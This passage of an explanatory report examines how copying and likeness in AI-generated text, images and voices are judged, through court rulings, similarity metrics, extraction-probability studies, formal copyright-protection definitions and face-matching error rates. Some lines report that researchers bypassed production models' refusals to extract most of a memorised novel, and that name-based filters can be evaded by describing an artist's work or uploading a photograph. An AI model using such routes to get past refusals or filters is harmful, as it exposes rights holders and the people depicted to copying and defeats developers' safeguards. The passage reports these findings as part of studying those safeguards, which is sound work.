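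A user can also leave out the artist's name. Stanton's opinion describes Steinberg's cover, from the two-way cross street to the lettering, in enough detail to serve as a prompt, and a filter that looks for names would not block it. Uploading a copy of the cover would work even better. OpenAI's rule, as worded, covers any attempt to imitate a living artist's style, so a careful grader could apply it to a description or an upload. The rule becomes a weak proxy when the check only looks for a name.

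There is still a serious case for the rule. Sobel describes how in 2022 a Reddit user trained a version of the image model Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published it for download. The new pictures had different compositions from hers but the same overall look. If copyright doesn't cover that resemblance, Mengert may have no remedy even if customers begin using the model instead of hiring her, but a developer can still choose to protect her. Blocking names also takes little effort, is predictable, and stops the easiest route to imitation, since many people who couldn't describe an artist's hatching can type her name.

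The rule forbids much that the law allows. Artists have always learned by imitating one another, and a teacher who wants to show a class how a living painter handles light is not copying any particular painting. A name filter would also refuse the illustrator herself unless it had an exception for her. Yet it would allow the output most likely to infringe, a redrawn ferry scene, as long as the user described the scene without naming her. The rule is therefore reasonable as a modest protection for artists' incomes but poor as a rule against copying. To prevent copying, a developer has to compare the finished picture with existing works.

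OpenAI may have dropped the rule for images, or it may still refuse living artists' names under a policy that its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't describe. The tests in the card have no category for copyright or artists' styles. The company presents the ability to change a picture's style while keeping more of its details as an improvement.

### Rulings on what models produce

Courts have begun to rule on AI outputs, but mainly in cases about exact text or famous characters, where resemblance is easier to prove than in disputes about style.

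On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the court found infringement both in the model itself and in its outputs. The court left the amount of damages for later. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, emphasises that the company operating a chatbot is liable when simple prompts produce full lyrics, so OpenAI couldn't shift responsibility to the user who had asked for a song.

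The recited lyrics in this case were easy to judge for similarity because anyone can check them against the originals. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* notes that GEMA also complained about hallucinated versions of the lyrics, which it called unauthorised adaptations. These are harder to judge because a court has to decide how much of the original song a garbled version must contain to count as copying.

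OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision covered only "a limited set of lyrics". The European Audiovisual Observatory agrees that the ruling applies to just nine songs but considers it a strong signal. It adds that the judges referred to a Hungarian case then pending before the EU's Court of Justice, which was expected to clarify the questions of interpretation. The Munich ruling isn't final, and the case is now before the city's higher regional court.

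In the United States, the main disputes about images concern characters. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringe. At this stage a judge considers only whether the claims could succeed if the studios' allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish how close a likeness has to be to infringe.

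The same studios are suing the image generator Midjourney in California, in two suits that the court merged in November 2025 (Law360). The studios, whose copyrighted characters include Superman (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*), claim that Midjourney copied their characters in training and then distributed copies to subscribers in the pictures it generated. Under Hand's principle, such characters are much easier to protect than a drawing style, because the studios have developed them in detail over many works.

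The dispute is partly about who is responsible for a copy when a user asks for it. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on some of the claims, arguing that a service isn't liable merely because some of its users infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that the law still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The parties were still exchanging evidence on 29 September, when a magistrate judge approved how Midjourney would hand over the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

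*Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains an earlier order in the case, from June 2026, in which the court decided that Midjourney couldn't force the studios to reveal prompts that had failed to produce the pictures in their complaint. A picture of Superman can show that the model is able to copy him, but without the failed attempts nobody can work out how often it does. That matters to a developer choosing a remedy, because a filter on prompts may be enough if the model draws Superman only when a user asks for him by name, but if it draws him whenever someone asks for a flying man in a cape, the developer has to check the pictures as well.

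## Measuring copied text and images

To check large numbers of finished outputs, a developer needs software that scores similarity. Any such score reflects a choice about which kinds of similarity to measure. Common text measures count shared words, so they catch recited lyrics but miss a plot retold in new words. Common image measures rely on a neural network, whose training determines which differences between two pictures affect the score.

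### Counting shared words

*N-gram overlap* is the proportion of word sequences of a chosen length, such as three words, that appear in both texts. The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. The ROUGE-L score, in its usual form, is twice the length of that list divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. The *longest common substring* is stricter because it allows no gaps.

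Suppose a very short story reads: "The boy counted the lamps until the ferry left the harbour. His father waved from the quay, then turned away. By morning the boy had forgotten his face." One model writes a different story that contains the line "The boy counted all the lamps until the ferry left the harbour." Another model retells the whole story: "A child tallied lights while the boat slipped out to sea. Dad raised a hand on shore and walked off. At dawn the child could no longer picture him."

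| Measure | Opening line with one word added | Whole plot in new words |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common subsequence | 11 of the line's 11 words | 2 of the story's 28 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Longest common substring | 8 words | 1 word |
| Original three-word sequences that reappear | 7 of 9 | 0 of 26 |

The retelling copies every event in the story, but the only wording it shares with the original is two uses of "the". Any plausible cut-off on these measures would flag the copied line and pass the retelling.

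Even unrelated texts score above zero because they share common words and phrases. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which combines six overlap measures, therefore uses as its baseline the overlap of a model it treats as safe. It also counts only ROUGE scores above 0.4. Other researchers set the threshold at 0.8, so they would accept a continuation that scores 0.6, which *Anchored Decoding* would count as a copy.

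### Plots and characters

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured literal and non-literal copying in the same models. In the literal test, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. A ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counted as copying. In the non-literal test, they gave the model the beginning of a story based on an event from one of 118 novels and asked it to write an original story. They had used GPT-4 to list about twenty main events from a study guide's summary of each novel, and a smaller language model then checked which of them appeared in the new story. More than five of these events counted as event copying. More than three of the novel's characters, excluding any named in the prompt, counted as character copying.

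The table gives the percentage of outputs above each cut-off. The two Llama models are open models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Exact words | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B with a block on copied word sequences | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

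These models are far out of date, but the third row still matters. The block rejects any word that would complete a sequence from a protected book. It almost eliminated literal copying but left the copying of plots and characters unchanged. A developer who measured only shared words would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. GPT-4 also did less literal copying than GPT-3.5 but more non-literal copying.

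The columns can't be compared with one another, because nobody knows whether six shared events amount to as much copying as a ROUGE-L score of 0.8. Among the non-literal measures, character copying depends on exact names, so a story about Harry Potter under another name would score zero. When Chen and colleagues compared the event check with human annotators, the annotators did not find about a third of the events it reported in the story, and it missed 13 per cent of the events they found. The events on the lists are described in about ten words on average, which is a fairly general level in Learned Hand's series. A high count shows that two stories share events at that level, but not whether the events are specific enough for copyright to protect.

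Later work measures non-literal copying in more detail, but this is still difficult. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) replaces name matching with language models that compare characters' traits, development and motives. *ISACL* (2025), which tries to predict copying from a model's internal activity, found paraphrase harder to detect than literal copying.

### The probability of getting a book back

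Overlap measures score one output, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it is more informative to calculate how often the model would reproduce a given passage. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in the passage gives its *extraction probability*, which is usually very small. Even a model that gives each correct token a 90 per cent chance would get 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

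*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated this probability for 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens of the text, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand.

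Cooper and colleagues tested this cut-off on text that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The cut-off is therefore very unlikely to produce false alarms. It probably misses some memorised text, but they preferred that to false alarms.

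Most models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. Its result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* depended heavily on the cut-off used. Passages with an extraction probability of at least 1 per cent covered 90.9 per cent of the book, but coverage fell to 75.4 per cent with a cut-off of 10 per cent and to 43.3 per cent with a cut-off of 50 per cent. The cut-off made little difference for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, where the corresponding figures were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent.

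The choice of reference matters even more, because an average over a collection is a poor guide to copying from a particular book. Across random passages from Books3, the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The result also depends on how much text the researcher supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at the 0.1 per cent cut-off rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the prompt grew from 50 tokens to 800. Having to supply long passages of a novel would make this an impractical way to pirate it, but Cooper and colleagues also recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from a prompt of only its first few words. They warn that a cut-off suited to proving memorisation may not suit copyright law, where the effort needed to copy may matter.

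Exact matching also misses a passage with one changed comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore added up the probabilities of all continuations within a small *edit distance* of the original. Edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model produced the exact text with probability 14.3 per cent. Adding two near-copies raised the total to at least 35.8 per cent. A fifty-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two tokens changed, so the method searches only the likely ones and reports a minimum. Allowing small edits makes the measure fairer to authors whose sentences a model has slightly altered, but the reworded ferry story would still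 differ by far too many tokens to count.

The products people use have safeguards that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these products in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches of text. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After bypassing the models' refusals, they recovered 95.8 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between products, so the figures are not a ranking, and most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. But the results show that a model can refuse to recite a book it has memorised almost completely.

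### Comparing pictures

Pictures have no words to count, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison fails if someone crops or flips the copy. Software instead uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a picture. The usual score is *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0.

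The meaning of a high score depends on which pairs the network learned to treat as alike. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, a network designed to find copies. It learns to give altered versions of one picture similar embeddings and to keep the embeddings of different pictures far apart. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a large collection of training images, reports that SSCD can match a picture with a copy that has been flipped, heavily cropped, recoloured, watermarked or placed on a new background.

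Style descriptors learn from different pairs. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced contrastive style descriptors (CSD). Their training alters images only in ways that preserve style, and treats two different pictures as a match if they share a label. The score therefore reflects the labellers' idea of style, and there is no settled definition to check it against. *DiffSim* (2024) proposes an alternative that uses an image generator's internal features, and it counts composition and perspective as style alongside colour and brushwork. On that definition, the position of the lamp in the night-train picture is part of its style, though a lawyer would probably treat it as evidence that the model had copied the ferry drawing.

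One score can't measure both copying and style because they require opposite kinds of training. A network has to ignore colour to recognise a recoloured copy of the ferry drawing, but it has to pay attention to colour and ignore the scene to recognise the illustrator's blues in a scene she never drew. The night-train picture would probably get a low copy score and a high style score, while a version of the ferry drawing in thick orange oil paint might get the reverse. If a developer averaged the two scores, both pictures could end up with the same middling number.

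Even with both scores, a developer may miss the cases that matter most in court. Columbia's poster changed Steinberg's picture far more than a crop or a new background would, so a copy detector might well miss it. A style descriptor would probably flag the poster, but it would also flag a sketch of Chicago that borrowed only Steinberg's line and lettering. Neither score isolates the matching buildings and shadows that persuaded Judge Stanton.

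### Choosing a cut-off

A developer can choose a cut-off by sampling pairs of pictures at increasing scores, having people decide which pairs are copies, and counting the false alarms and misses at each possible cut-off. Moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of mistake generally increases the other.

| Cut-off | Copies caught | Copies missed | False alarms | Share of flagged pictures that are copies |
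|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 19,980 (2% of the rest) | 5% |
| 0.75 | 700 | 300 | 999 (0.1% of the rest) | 41% |

Even at the stricter cut-off, most flagged pictures are not copies, because copies are rare. A developer who sends flagged pictures to a human reviewer might accept the lower cut-off, but blocking them automatically would mean wrongly telling nearly 20,000 users that they had copied something.

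A cut-off chosen for one purpose may therefore be wrong for another. *MONET* removes pictures that score above 0.75, which makes sense when a mistake removes one training image out of a huge number. According to its documentation, some images made from the same template scored 0.91 and 0.92, although their data and titles were completely different. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 would still have removed them, but it would have kept every altered copy that scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

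*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2023) describes a copy-detection correction that deals with part of this problem. The software also compares the new picture with a background collection, then subtracts a multiple of its similarity to one of the closest pictures there. Suppose the night-train picture scores 0.70 against the ferry drawing and 0.60 against a background picture of somebody at a dark window. If the multiple is 1, the corrected score is 0.10. Another picture with the same 0.70 but only 0.20 against the background keeps 0.50. The correction discounts resemblance that many pictures share, which roughly matches the intuition that anyone may draw a lamp and a dark window. It works only as well as the background collection, and a collection with few night scenes would make the lamp look distinctive.

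### A limit in bits

All these measures compare an output with a work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed to compare the model with another model instead. For each protected work C, they imagine a *safe* model that never had access to C. If it produces something like C, that is a coincidence. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

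p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

Here p is the probability under the real model and safe_C is the probability under the safe one. Each extra bit of k doubles the maximum ratio of p to safe_C for an output. The same bound holds for any group of outputs, including all those that a court would find substantially similar to C, so Vyas and colleagues don't have to define similarity themselves.

If the safe model would produce something similar to C with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and k is 20, the real model does so with probability at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁸⁰. Access to C can make copying up to about a million times more likely, but copying remains practically impossible. For a short or ordinary work, the same k may give no guarantee. If the safe model would match a two-line verse with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about once in a thousand attempts, the bound becomes 2¹⁰, which is no limit because a probability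 can't exceed 1. Vyas and colleagues accept that a suitable k will differ between, for example, poems and images.

One of their methods for building such a model splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one model outputs a song half the time and the other never does, the lower probability is zero, so the combined model never outputs the song. It can still produce material that both models learned.

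They also tested a variant that rejects an output when the original model is much more likely to produce it than a safe model is. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of tiny photographs, and the original model reproduced both. With the threshold, k, set at 500, the filter rejected 3.5 per cent of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. A threshold of 500 is small here, because they estimated that a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The probability of producing something merely similar would be higher, and they give no figure for it.

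The definition makes some of the five choices explicitly. The reference is a single work, because Vyas and colleagues hold that copyright doesn't cover a style. A night-train picture that drew on all of the illustrator's drawings, but only slightly on any one of them, would pass. The prompt supplies the context. If a user pastes in a song and asks the model to print it, the safe model would also print it, so the definition allows the copy, much as OpenAI's exception for supplied material seems to.

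### Objections and a second attempt

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. Such definitions count any strong influence of a work on the output as copying, even where copyright law allows it, as it does for ideas and often for parody. A model that has never encountered a song is very unlikely to produce a parody of it, so near access-freeness suppresses such parodies.

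Training the safe model for that song on the song doesn't solve the problem, because the real model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. Any of those that wasn't trained on the song gives the parody almost no probability. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that all the safe models would have to be trained on the song, which defeats their purpose.

The definition is too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. One example is Andy Warhol's series of portraits of the singer Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on Goldsmith's photograph could still reproduce what was original in the photograph, yet the definition would count that model as safe. Vyas and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested removing related works together, but someone then has to decide which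 works are related.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so small leaks add up. For example, if a work can be stored in 500 bits and k is 20, a model could reveal the next 20 bits of the work in reply to each prompt, while the safe model produces random bits. The safe model has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of producing the same bits, so every reply stays within the limit, but after 25 prompts the user has the whole work.

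Cohen also showed that taking the lower of two probabilities can fail on a single prompt. In that method, k isn't fixed in advance and can become very large for some prompts. He constructed a training procedure under which a plain description of a book's ideas retrieves its full text. The models in his proofs are deliberately artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings, but the proofs show that the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

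His alternative protects users who are careful not to copy. It compares the same user with the real model and in a *clean room*, where the model's training data includes neither the work nor anything derived from it. If the user would rarely copy in the clean room, they should rarely copy with the real model. This requirement covers a whole series of prompts, which closes the gap in the earlier definition. A user who sets out to reproduce a book gets no protection, because they would copy in the clean room too.

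Cohen proved that a model can meet this standard if the developer trains it with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training item can affect the result, and if no copyrighted work contributes expression to more than one item. The risk of copying is then at most roughly e^ε × N × β, where ε is the strength of the privacy limit (smaller is stricter), N is the number of copyrighted works behind the training data, and β is the user's risk in the clean room. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a one-in-ten risk needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even a one-in-ten risk requires a user near the careful end of that range. He calls the result mostly theoretical and considers it hopeless to build a clean enough dataset for training a large general model from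 scratch.

Replying to Elkin-Koren and colleagues, Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but he thinks they are attacking a claim nobody made. He is looking for conditions sufficient to prevent copying. If those conditions are too strict, they can be improved later, but if they are too lenient, they have failed, so he insists that each work's expression appear only once in the data. This requirement answers the Warhol example, at least where somebody can trace the portraits to the photograph. It does not answer the complaint about parody, and a developer who adopted the standard would be choosing to lose some lawful outputs.

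*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a rival definition, under which an output infringes a work only if the model could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. This definition has the opposite weakness, because it gives the illustrator less protection the more she has published. The paper proves that, if very unusual new works are rare enough, the share of possible outputs that infringe nothing approaches 100 per cent as the training collection grows. With several hundred of her drawings in the data, the model might not need any single one to generate the night-train picture, or even a close copy of the ferry scene.

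Both this definition and near access-freeness depend on how a model would have behaved with different training data, which a grader can't work out from the two pictures alone.

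## When a generated face or voice resembles a real person

An artist who independently creates the same picture as someone else does not infringe copyright, but rules about likeness often make no exception for independent creation. A model can generate a face that happens to match a real woman's, and an impressionist can imitate a famous voice without using any of the original recording. Whether either counts as taking a person's likeness depends on the rule's criteria.

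### Request, recognition and measurement

A rule can be based on the *request*, meaning whether the user named a real person or supplied their photograph or a recording of them. It can also be based on *recognition*, meaning whether people who see or hear the output would think of someone in particular, or on *measurement*, meaning whether software scores the output as a match for that person. Policies often use a phrase such as "depicting a real person" without distinguishing between these tests, which can give different answers.

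Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic image of a woman asleep on a night train, without naming anyone, and the model happens to give her a face almost identical to a real illustrator's. The illustrator's sister would recognise her at once, while strangers would see an anonymous passenger. Software that compared the image with the illustrator's passport photograph would probably report a match.

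Another user names the prime minister and asks for a cartoon with an enormous chin and tiny eyes. Nearly everyone in the country recognises him in the cartoon. Face-matching software may not, because it distorts the proportions that the software learned from photographs.

Finally, a company records an actress with her consent and builds a synthetic voice from the recordings. She happens to sound like a film star, and the synthetic voice reminds many listeners of the star. Good speaker-recognition software would probably match the voice to the actress instead.

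| Output | Did anyone name or supply the person? | Do people recognise the person? | Does software report a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance lookalike of the illustrator | No | Only those who know her | Probably, if it has her photograph |
| Caricature of the prime minister | Yes | Nearly everyone | Probably not |
| Soundalike of the film star | No | Many listeners | Probably not with the star |

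A filter on names would stop only the caricature, which many people would defend as political comment. A filter that measured similarity would stop only the lookalike, whose resemblance nobody intended. A rule based on public recognition would cover the caricature and the soundalike but miss the illustrator, because she isn't famous.

### An imitation voice and a robot in a wig

Two Ninth Circuit decisions show how far a likeness can extend beyond a person's actual face and voice. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like the original record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

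California's statute on the commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness didn't help Midler because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own, but the court allowed her claim under the state's judge-made law. It limited the ruling to cases where an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The evidence of imitation came from the agency's instructions, and the evidence of recognition came from people who had told Midler that the singer sounded exactly like her, so nobody had to measure how similar the two voices were.

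*White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992) went further. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The court held that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that Samsung might still have taken her identity, because the details of the scene together pointed to her. A face matcher would have found no human face in the advertisement to compare.

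Both cases went to trial after these rulings, and juries awarded each woman about $400,000. But some judges thought the *White* ruling gave celebrities too much protection. In a dissent, Judge Alarcón wrote that nobody could mistake the robot for White. When the court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Kozinski objected that it had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them. His objection matters more for a model that draws jokes and homages than for a company advertising video recorders. A developer who applied the *White* standard to all outputs would have to block a comic strip with a robot game-show hostess, even though both cases concerned advertising.

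### "Readily identifiable"

The United States has no national law that gives everyone a right over digital imitations of themselves. The main proposal is the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which would give each individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The bill defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. It covers works in which the person did not perform or appear, as well as real performances that somebody has materially altered.

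The bill remains a proposal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports.

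The definition would exclude several of the cases above. Hedwig's performance was not computer-generated, and neither Samsung's robot nor the cartoon of the prime minister is a highly realistic picture of a person. The cartoon would have a second defence because the bill exempts genuine satire and parody, along with news, commentary and some documentary uses. A documentary loses its exemption if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part.

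The bill's definitions require a person to be "readily identifiable" but don't specify who must recognise them. The sleeping passenger may be a replica if recognition by the illustrator's sister is enough, but probably isn't if a member of the general public has to recognise her. She can also qualify without anyone having named her. Intent matters later, when a court decides who is liable. A person who publishes the picture is liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is an unauthorised replica. A website that hosts users' uploads is generally liable only after it has received a notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. The accidental lookalike could therefore circulate lawfully until somebody points out the resemblance.

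The bill treats toolmakers more leniently than publishers. It covers a product only if its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, it has little other commercial use, or it is marketed for that purpose. A general image generator would rarely meet any of these conditions, so a developer that refuses all pictures of real people is going beyond what the bill would require.

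Some states already have broader rules. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also protects a readily identifiable voice, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The federal bill would leave that law in place, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). A developer could therefore meet the federal standard and still violate state law.

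### Opting out and opting in

OpenAI has used opposite defaults for pictures and video. When it released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it allowed images of adult public figures from a text prompt alone and let those who objected opt out. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that this was much more permissive than the policy for DALL-E. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of underage public figures and images that broke its other rules, such as those on erotic content.

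Jang (2025), the head of model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to define a public figure, which is hard to do consistently for local councillors or people who were briefly in the news. But the people depicted have to know that the list exists and act on it themselves. The policy also doesn't settle which kind of similarity to check. If the software checks the list only against names in prompts, a user can describe the person or upload a photograph instead.

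OpenAI had a stricter rule for photographs. The July 2025 version of *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* required the explicit consent of any real person whose picture a user edited. Under these two rules, a user could generate a senator at a bus stop by typing the senator's name, but needed permission to put a colleague's photograph in the same scene. The difference makes some sense because an uploaded photograph can expose someone with no public role. But the model usually cannot check consent, so the rule mainly governs what users may do.

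According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the company took measures to stop its video app, Sora, from depicting public figures unless they had opted in by enrolling their own appearance and voice as a "character". People who enrolled could decide who used their character and withdraw permission at any time. Users who uploaded photographs of family or friends had to attest that those people consented. OpenAI said its rules were tighter for video than for images because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. It closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

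People who have died can't enrol or object. In October 2025, after a complaint from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, OpenAI paused Sora videos of him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Taken literally, this principle has no end date, so it is broader than the Senate bill. Under the bill, the right would end ten years after death unless renewed, and after 70 years at most. OpenAI's principle also doesn't settle what happens when relatives disagree.

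OpenAI's current rule for images is less explicit. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI states that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate its usage policies, but gives no general rule on public figures. Its safety tests put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in the same category as religious satire and attempts to trick the model. For one of the two models tested, 1.64 per cent of the prompts in this category led to a forbidden image that the filters would not have blocked. Because that figure covers the whole category, it doesn't show how often the filters missed a forbidden image of a real person.

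Few of these rules distinguish a painting from a photograph. Two that do are the March 2025 rule on minors, which covered only photorealistic images, and the Senate bill, which covers only highly realistic ones. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art more leniently than photorealistic pictures of public figures, because fine art is less likely to deceive. A moderator logged the idea for consideration but promised nothing. The proposal is persuasive if the rule exists to prevent deception, because few people would mistake an oil painting of a senator accepting a bribe for evidence. The medium matters much less if the rule protects people's control over how others show them, since a humiliating painting can be as unwelcome as a humiliating photograph.

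### How software matches people

Face and voice matchers compare embeddings, as image detectors do, but they use different training pairs. A face network learns to give similar embeddings to different photographs of the same person, whatever the lighting, expression or haircut. A voice network learns to do the same for different recordings of one speaker, whatever the words. If the similarity between two embeddings exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match.

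The *false match rate* is the proportion of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The *false non-match rate* is the proportion of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Neither rate is the probability that a particular match is correct, because that also depends on the share of comparisons that involve the same person.

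In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-recognition software on a collection of 26.6 million photographs. The most accurate software failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.2 per cent of searches. But every person searched for was in the collection, and the software always returned its best candidate. An invented face belongs to nobody in the collection, so the best candidate is always wrong. A filter therefore needs a similarity threshold below which it returns nobody, and the 0.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how often invented faces would exceed that threshold.

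An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that, in one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often between 10 and 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. False non-match rates varied much less. Newer software makes fewer errors, but a developer who sets one threshold for everybody may still wrongly block pictures of some groups far more often than others. NIST used photographs of real people, so its results don't carry over to drawings.

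### Searching for everyone at once

Suppose a developer wants to stop its model from producing any public figure, whether or not the user names one. It compares every generated face with photographs of 100,000 public figures, using software with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A face that belongs to nobody on the list will produce, on average, 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, so the filter would block almost every face.

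| False match rate | Average false matches per innocent face | Innocent faces blocked by the full search | Innocent faces blocked when checking one named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | About 9.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | About 0.1% | 0.000001% |

Real comparisons are not independent, because an average-looking face may resemble dozens of people on the list while a distinctive one resembles none. The mean is still ten, but more of the errors involve ordinary-looking faces, so the filter would block somewhat fewer faces than the table shows. The developer could use a much stricter threshold, but the filter would then miss more of the real public figures, especially in profile or poor light.

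Comparing a generated face with one person instead of a long list avoids most false matches. If a user names a senator and the developer checks the result only against the senator's photograph, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that one in 10,000 faces that don't depict the senator is wrongly blocked. The software doesn't have to search for a match because the request already identifies the person. This is a good technical reason for a developer to check who was named before checking whom the picture resembles, even though a named-person filter misses lookalikes of people the user didn't name. Developers can also shorten the list by including only people who ask for protection.

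### Enrolled faces on YouTube

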